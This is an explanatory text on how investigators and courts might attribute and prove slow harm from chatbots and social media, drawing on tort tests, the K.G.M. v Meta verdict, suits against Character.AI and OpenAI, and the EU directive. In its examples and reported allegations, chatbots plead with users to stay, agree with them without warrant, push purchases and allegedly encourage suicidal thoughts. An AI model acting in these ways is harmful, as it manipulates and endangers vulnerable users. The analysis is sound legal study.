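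Suppose isolated people have a 6% risk of depression if they use neither of two companion apps heavily, and a 12% risk if they use either or both heavily. For someone who uses both, removing one app leaves the risk at 12%. Each app therefore has an attributable fraction of zero, and each company could truthfully claim that its own app made no difference, although removing both would prevent half the cases. Shapley values would assign each app 3 of the 6 extra percentage points. An investigator should estimate the combined effect before dividing it between the apps.

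The comparison must also specify what happens to the other products. If one app had never existed, Tom might have spent the same hours on its rival. Or the products may have contributed in different ways, with the companion app keeping him up at night while the assistant agreed that his friends were to blame. If removing either one would have prevented his depression, each would be assigned all of the harm, and the shares would again add up to more than 100%.

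It is often hard to tell products apart from the records. In the Vanderbilt study, the notes identified the product as ChatGPT in 15 of the 28 cases. In Tom's case, the investigator should merge the timestamps from every service into one timeline and count behaviours, such as pleas or unwarranted agreement, instead of brands, because two apps may run on the same model.

If he is willing, Tom could also stop using the products one at a time, a few weeks apart, while someone tracks his mood and sleep. This is much safer than re-exposure, but nobody should delay removing a product that seems dangerous for the sake of the test. The order matters, since removing the first app may have no effect while the second is still in use.

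A trial could separate the effects of two products better by randomising the companion app's pleas and the assistant's unwarranted agreement independently. This would create four groups, whose risks would fill in a table like the one for heavy use and isolation. Each extra product doubles the number of groups, so a full trial of five products would need 32.

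## Proving cumulative harm to courts and regulators

Who has to pay for a harm depends on more than how much each product contributed to it. In most civil cases, a claimant must prove that a company did something wrong, that the claimant suffered a kind of harm the law compensates, and that the wrong caused the harm. The usual standard of proof is the balance of probabilities, or more likely than not. Courts have more than one test for causation, and a claim for slow harm can pass one and fail another.

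### Three legal tests

The but-for test asks whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's wrong. The wrong is often only part of what the product does. If a companion app is lawful but its pleas to stay online are negligent, the court has to imagine the same app without the pleas. Even if all of Tom's heavy use counted as the company's wrong, his 50% probability of causation would not meet the usual civil standard, which requires more than 50%.

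The test also fails when either of two causes would have been enough to cause the harm. In the earlier example, either companion app alone was enough to double the risk of depression, so a person who used both would lose against both companies.

California's courts ask whether the wrong was a substantial factor in causing the harm. The state's standard jury instruction defines this as a factor that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm, and that is more than remote or trivial. It need not be the only cause. The but-for test usually still applies, meaning that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it. But the courts make an exception for independent causes that were each sufficient to cause the harm, so the user of the two apps could win.

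Courts in England and Scotland sometimes accept proof that a defendant materially contributed to a harm, meaning that the contribution was more than negligible. The leading case is Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw (House of Lords, 1956). Wardlaw developed a lung disease after eight years of breathing silica dust in a steel foundry. Most of the dust came from pneumatic hammers, and nobody then knew how to prevent it. The rest came from grinders whose dust extractors the employer had failed to maintain. Wardlaw could not show that he would have stayed well without the dust from the grinders, but the judges still held the employer liable because that dust had added more than a negligible amount to the total.

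A companion app could resemble the foundry, with hours of lawful conversation as the hammer dust and the pleas as the grinder dust. But doctors in 1956 already knew that silica builds up in the lungs and that every source adds to the dose. Nobody has shown that the effects of pleas accumulate in this way, so a claimant who relies on Bonnington needs scientific evidence that they do.

### Dividing the harm between causes

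Whether a court divides the damages depends largely on whether it can divide the harm. Hearing loss is divisible because more noise makes it worse, while a death is indivisible.

In Holtby v Brigham & Cowan (2000), a marine fitter had asbestosis, scarring of the lungs that worsens with the dose of asbestos. He had worked for the defendant for about half of his exposure and for other companies for the rest. England's Court of Appeal held that the defendant should pay only for its own contribution. It let the trial judge's 25% reduction in damages stand, although dividing them by length of exposure would have cut them by about half. Courts can therefore divide damages roughly without measuring the dose exactly.

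Lost sleep would probably be divisible. If the woman with the companion app lost an hour a night and the pleas accounted for 40 minutes of it, the company might pay for two-thirds. Psychiatric illness is harder to divide. In BAE Systems v Konczak (2017), a secretary who was already under stress at work broke down after a manager remarked that women take things more emotionally than men. Her employer wanted to pay for only part of the illness. The Court of Appeal said a court should ask whether the harm can be divided, not whether it had several causes, and upheld the decision not to divide hers. A court that took the same view of Tom's depression could make one company pay for all of it, though it could still reduce damages if he would probably have become depressed later anyway.

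Cancer is usually an indivisible injury, and people who worked with asbestos often cannot tell whose fibres caused it. In Rutherford v Owens-Illinois (1997), California's Supreme Court held that a claimant must first prove exposure to the defendant's product, then show, to a reasonable medical probability, that this exposure was a substantial factor in the risk of developing the cancer. The claimant does not have to trace the fibres that started the disease. The jury had assigned Owens-Illinois only 1.2% of the fault, and the company was still liable. Under California law, a defendant generally pays for pain and distress in proportion to its share of the fault, but a court can order any one defendant to pay all the medical bills and lost earnings.

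The court was dealing with a substance already known to cause cancer, and it refused to make the companies disprove causation. General causation is still disputed for chatbots and depression, so a claimant who used four chatbots and wanted the same rule could not skip to asking whose product added to the risk.

### K.G.M. v Meta and YouTube

The fullest court test so far of slow psychological harm from product design was a social media case. The claimant, K.G.M., was 20 at the time of the verdict. She began using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9, according to PBS's *Instagram and YouTube found liable in landmark social media addiction trial*. She said the platforms had addicted her as a child and worsened her existing mental health struggles, according to Huamani and Ortutay's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial*. TikTok and Snap settled before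 the trial.

K.G.M.'s lawyers needed evidence of both general and specific causation. The Los Angeles Superior Court's *Ruling on Submitted Matter* (2025), which sent the case to trial, describes some of it. Bagot, an expert witness, concluded that features such as autoplay, which starts the next video without a click, could cause the kinds of mental harm K.G.M. described. K.G.M. testified that autoplay contributed to her addiction, that endless scrolling harmed her, and that social media contributed to her anxiety and depression. Her mother said she would never have given her daughter a phone if she had known of the dangers, which supported the claim that the companies should have warned users.

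The companies replied that any harm K.G.M. suffered online came from what other people posted. This argument could have ended the case, because a US law, Section 230, generally protects platforms from liability for their users' content. According to Thomson Reuters (2026), the other main dispute was whether the platforms' design or K.G.M.'s own life and background caused her injury.

None of the evidence in the order shows how K.G.M. would have fared on the same platforms without autoplay or endless scrolling. Bagot's general opinion could not establish that, and people are poor judges of what caused their own depression. But Judge Carolyn Kuhl had to decide only whether there was enough evidence for a jury to consider. She also rejected Meta's "but-for" argument that Section 230 should apply because there would have been no harm without the content. That ruling concerned immunity, and K.G.M.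 still had to prove that the design had harmed her.

Kuhl told jurors that they could hold the companies liable only for harm caused by the platforms' design or operation, according to AEI's *Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict Is Troubling*, which criticises the outcome. The jurors then answered seven questions about each company, as the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026) and its *Verdict Form — YouTube* (2026) show:

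1. Was the company negligent in designing or operating the platform?
2. Was that negligence a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M.?
3. Did the company know, or should it have known, that the platform was likely to be dangerous for minors?
4. Did it know, or should it have known, that users would not realise this?
5. Did it fail to warn adequately?
6. Would a reasonable company have warned?
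7. Was the failure to warn a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M.?

On 25 March 2026 the jury answered yes to every question for both companies. The votes were 10 to 2 on negligence and harm and 9 to 3 on damages, according to the Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million*. California requires at least nine of twelve jurors to agree. Two days before the verdict, the jurors told Kuhl they were struggling to agree about one of the companies, and she warned that a deadlock would mean at least a partial retrial, the San Fernando Sun reported.

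The jury awarded $3 million in compensation, with Meta to pay 70% and YouTube 30%, according to MyNewsLA's *Meta, YouTube Seek New Trial in Bellwether in Addiction Liability Case* (2026). Applying the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, it also found that both companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud. It added $3 million in punitive damages, divided in roughly the same way, which brought Meta's total to about $4.2 million and YouTube's to about $1.8 million.

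The *Verdict Form — Compensatory Damages and Claim of Punitive Conduct* listed only Meta and YouTube and required their shares to add up to 100%. It had no line for TikTok, Snap, K.G.M.'s family or her earlier difficulties. If the jurors made any allowance for those causes, they did so when they set the damages at $3 million, and the form does not show how much. Meta's 70% share therefore does not mean that Instagram caused 70% of K.G.M.'s depression, and an investigator should not cite the split as an estimate of each platform's causal effect.

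In June 2026 Kuhl refused the companies a new trial. *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit* (Sunil, 2026) reports that Kuhl found substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed K.G.M., regardless of the content K.G.M. saw there. This means the jury had enough evidence for its verdict, but another jury could hear similar evidence and disagree. Both companies plan to appeal. YouTube argues that its notifications, likes and curated feeds are forms of speech. If an appeal court agrees, it could overturn the verdict without reconsidering whether those features harmed anyone.

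The verdict does not bind other courts, but it shows that a jury can accept a claim of psychological harm that built up over a childhood without being caused by a single event. When Kuhl ruled, more than 3,300 similar cases were pending in California's state courts and about 2,400 in a federal court there.

### The states' case against Meta

A much larger trial, in a case that 29 states had brought against Meta, began in Oakland in August 2026 and ended without a verdict. Meta settled with 47 states the week after it began, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that the judge later approved the agreement.

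The sum, about 8% of Meta's revenue in 2025, is not evidence of how much harm the platforms did, because companies also settle to avoid the cost of a trial, the risk of a larger award and the publicity. The other terms may be more useful to investigators. Meta agreed to a hard cap on children's daily use, an end to push notifications during weekday school hours, and limits on features such as "like" counts. Researchers could measure children's sleep and mood before and after each change and compare the results with those of a group it did not affect. They might learn more about causation this way than the trial would have shown.

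State authorities also have an easier task than K.G.M. did, because under consumer protection laws they can often win penalties for deceptive conduct without proving that it made a particular person ill. Sunil reports that a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in such a case, where the state accused the company of misleading users about safety and enabling child sexual exploitation.

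### Lawsuits over chatbots

No court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury by 25 October 2026, according to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026). Moen used federal court records and attorneys general's websites, so a state court ruling would have been easier to miss.

The most important ruling came in May 2025, in a suit by Megan Garcia alleging that the Character.AI app caused the death of her 14-year-old son. She had sued Character Technologies, which makes the app, along with its founders and Google. The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, but she let most of the claims continue. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, such as missing age checks, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. She also declined to hold, at that stage, that a chatbot's output is speech protected by the US Constitution. No court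 in the case decided whether the app had caused the death, because the parties settled. Garcia's case and three suits by other families ended under settlements in October 2026, and the terms of hers are not on the court record.

The distinction between a defect and an idea will be hard to apply to slow manipulation. A company's instruction that the chatbot plead whenever a user tries to leave looks like design. A habit of agreeing, learned in training, also comes from the company's choices, but it appears only in what the chatbot writes. R Street's *What K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms Means for Liability and Free Speech* objects that almost everything an AI system does reflects some design decision, so calling an output "design" could remove the protection for speech altogether. This objection is serious, but a claimant can partly answer it with evidence of a repeated behaviour that the company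 could switch off without restricting the topics the chatbot discusses.

Families have also sued OpenAI. In August 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine alleged in a California court that ChatGPT had become their son's closest confidant over several months and had encouraged his suicidal thoughts before he died. OpenAI replied that his suicidal thoughts began years before he used ChatGPT, and that it had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both claims could be true and ChatGPT could still have contributed to his death. A chatbot can refer someone to a helpline one day and discourage them from talking to their family the next, so a court would need to see the messages in order. Earlier suicidal thoughts could mean that he would have died anyway, or that he was more sensitive to what the chatbot wrote.

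Seven more suits followed in November 2025, some over deaths and others over delusions and breakdowns. Florida sued OpenAI under consumer protection law in June 2026, and at least six more states did so on 14 October. No court had ruled on any of the state suits by 25 October.

A claimant who wins may still collect little if the company is bankrupt. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company had more than $50 million in debt and that Disney opened the bidding for its assets at $20 million. Anyone with a possible claim against a struggling company should ask a court early for an order to preserve the chat logs, because a buyer may have no reason to keep them.

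### Gradual financial loss

English gambling law is the best legal guide to slow financial harm, and the but-for test has been a serious obstacle to claimants there. WLR Daily's *Calvert v William Hill Credit Ltd* (2008) describes a pathological gambler who had arranged for a bookmaker to stop taking his telephone bets. The bookmaker failed to do so, and he lost heavily. The court awarded him no damages because he would probably have placed ruinous bets with other bookmakers.

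The same difficulty arose for Lee Gibson, who lost more than £1.4 million on Betfair's exchange between 2009 and 2019. According to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Lee Paul Gibson v TSE Malta LP (t/a Betfair)* (2025), the trial judge was not satisfied that Betfair had caused the loss, since Gibson would have gambled elsewhere to the same extent. The judge also found that Betfair neither knew nor should have known about his gambling problem, which he had hidden while showing the company evidence of his wealth. Gibson's other arguments depended on overturning the findings about Betfair's knowledge, but the Court of Appeal thought the evidence amply supported the finding that he had hidden his problem.

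An AI shopping company could likewise argue that a customer would have overspent in another shop. That argument is weaker if the assistant created the urge to buy rather than serving an existing one. Records from other shops can help show which happened. If the customer's total spending across all shops fell when the assistant stopped pushing sales, the extra spending probably had not just moved from a rival. A company may also find it harder than Betfair did to deny knowing about a problem if its own chatbot received the customer's nightly messages about debt.

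*RTM v Bonne Terre* comes closer to manipulation by targeted messages. RTM, an anonymous recovering gambling addict, sued Sky Betting and Gaming over its use of his data and its marketing, including emails that arrived on average twice a day. He claimed that these made him gamble and lose more. In January 2025 the High Court ruled in his favour, holding that he had not validly consented to the marketing because of his gambling problem, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Gambling with Consent* (2025). It left damages to be decided later.

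The Court of Appeal overturned that ruling in *RTM v Bonne Terre Limited & Anor* (2026). It held that consent depends on what a person did, such as ticking a box, and on whether the choice was free, specific, informed and unambiguous when viewed from outside, not on the person's state of mind. Lord Justice Warby objected that the High Court's approach implied a scale for the quality of consent with no identifiable units or threshold. Anyone asking a court to find that manipulation impaired a user's reasoning should expect the same objection, which is another reason to define the threshold in advance.

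Warby also suggested that if a customer tells a company about a condition that casts real doubt on their ability to choose freely, their consent might not count as unambiguous. Using their data might also be unfair if the company knew, or should have known, that something was compromising their ability to choose. RTM had not argued either point, so these are only suggestions, but they may be relevant to chatbots, whose users often disclose such conditions.

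On 28 September 2026, the UK Supreme Court gave RTM permission for part of a further appeal, according to its case page, *Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)* (2026). No court has yet decided whether the marketing increased his losses. To test whether it did, an investigator could use records from all his bookmakers to compare his bets in the hours after each marketing email with his bets at the same times on days without one.

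### The EU's new liability rules

The EU's Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, goes further to help claimants. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and EU countries apply it through their own laws. The claimant must prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the damage, but does not have to prove negligence.

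Under the directive, damage includes medically recognised harm to psychological health. Tom's depression would qualify, but the companion app user's smaller social life would not. Her lost sleep might qualify, but only if a doctor diagnosed a disorder. The directive does not cover purely financial losses, so the shopper who lost $528 would have to rely on other laws.

A claimant with enough evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. For a slow harm, useful evidence would include the full log, the model's settings on each date and any internal experiments with the feature. The directive also lets courts presume some of what a claimant would normally have to prove.

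| What has happened or what the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company fails to disclose evidence as ordered | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| The product obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and the harm is typical of that defect | The defect caused the harm |
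| Proof is excessively difficult, for example because of scientific complexity, and a defect or causal link is likely | A defect, a causal link or both |

The company can rebut any of these presumptions. How much they help in chatbot cases will depend on how judges read words such as "typical" and "likely". Harm "typical" of sycophancy is hard to identify because the trials have found effects on attachment and on whom people want to confide in, but not on depression. If "likely" means "more likely than not", the last presumption adds little to the ordinary standard of proof, so claimants will argue that it means something less. A breach of the AI Act's ban on manipulation might count as breaking a safety rule, but a claimant would first have to prove the breach.

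Other parts of the directive also help people claim for slow harm. A third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce a company's liability, although a court can reduce the damages if the user was at fault. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the claimant can recover full compensation from any of them. The usual ten-year deadline for claims extends to 25 years when an injury was slow to appear.

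The starting date could cause disputes because companies update chatbots frequently. The older rules still apply to products that were on the market before that date, but a substantial modification can make an existing product count as a new one. A person who uses the same app from 2025 to 2028 might therefore have claims under both sets of rules, so an investigator should record which version was running when each part of the harm occurred.

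### Reporting duties

Lawmakers can also require companies to report data before anyone sues. California's SB 243, a companion chatbot law that took effect in January 2026, requires operators to publish a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, they must also tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many times they referred users to crisis services and how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. The reports must not identify users.

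These figures will be of little use for measuring cumulative harm. A rise in referrals could mean that more users are in distress, that the app has more users, or that its detection has improved. The law does not require operators to report how long people use an app, how often it sends messages pleading with them to stay, or whether their use keeps growing.

SB 243 also requires an app to remind known minors to take a break at least every three hours during continuing use. A teenager who chatted for two and a half hours every night might never see a reminder. Counting weekly hours would better measure cumulative exposure. An annual report would be more useful for assessing cumulative harm if it gave the distribution of weekly hours, the number of pleas to stay per attempt to leave, and the results of any experiment that turned those pleas off.

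The law makes some private claims easier. A person injured by a violation can recover their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. They still have to show that the violation injured them, but a case can be worth bringing even if the loss is small.

### Should claimants have less to prove?

Supporters of a lighter burden of proof on claimants point out that the company holds most of the evidence and can run an experiment with the pleas switched off, which a claimant can't do. If uncertainty always counts against the claimant, a company may be better off not running the experiment. Presuming causation would reverse that incentive, because the company would need good evidence to defend itself.

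The ordinary standard can also leave real harm uncompensated. Suppose 500,000 of an app's 10 million heavy users become depressed in a year, and the app has raised their risk by 10%. About 45,000 of them would not have become depressed that year without it. But each person's chance of being among them is only about 9%, so on this evidence alone all 500,000 would lose their cases.

The same example supports the case against easing the burden. If a court presumed causation for everyone and the company could not rebut that presumption person by person, the company would pay for about 455,000 cases of depression it did not cause. Depression is common and chatbot use is widespread, so an app that harmed nobody could face a very large number of claims. Its maker might respond by removing features that comfort people. R Street expects uncertain liability to make developers restrict lawful information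 and disable useful features.

R Street also argues that courts should consider how users behave. That seems fair when someone deliberately works around a safeguard, but less persuasive when the complaint is that the app wore down the user's ability to stop, because the company would then be citing the effect of its own manipulation as a defence.

Courts could instead award each person 9% of their loss. The company would then pay roughly the right total, but the people it harmed would receive far too little and everyone else would receive something for an illness the app did not cause. Proportional awards also require a reliable estimate of the extra risk, which nobody yet has for chatbots and depression.

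The argument for giving claimants easier access to evidence is stronger than the argument for presuming causation. A disclosure order takes some of an innocent company's time and somewhat reduces its users' privacy, but a mistaken presumption could make the company lose the whole case. A sensible rule would require claimants to show that the behaviour can cause the kind of harm they suffered. It would then shift the burden of proof to the company if the company had destroyed or withheld the logs, or ignored its own evidence of that harm.
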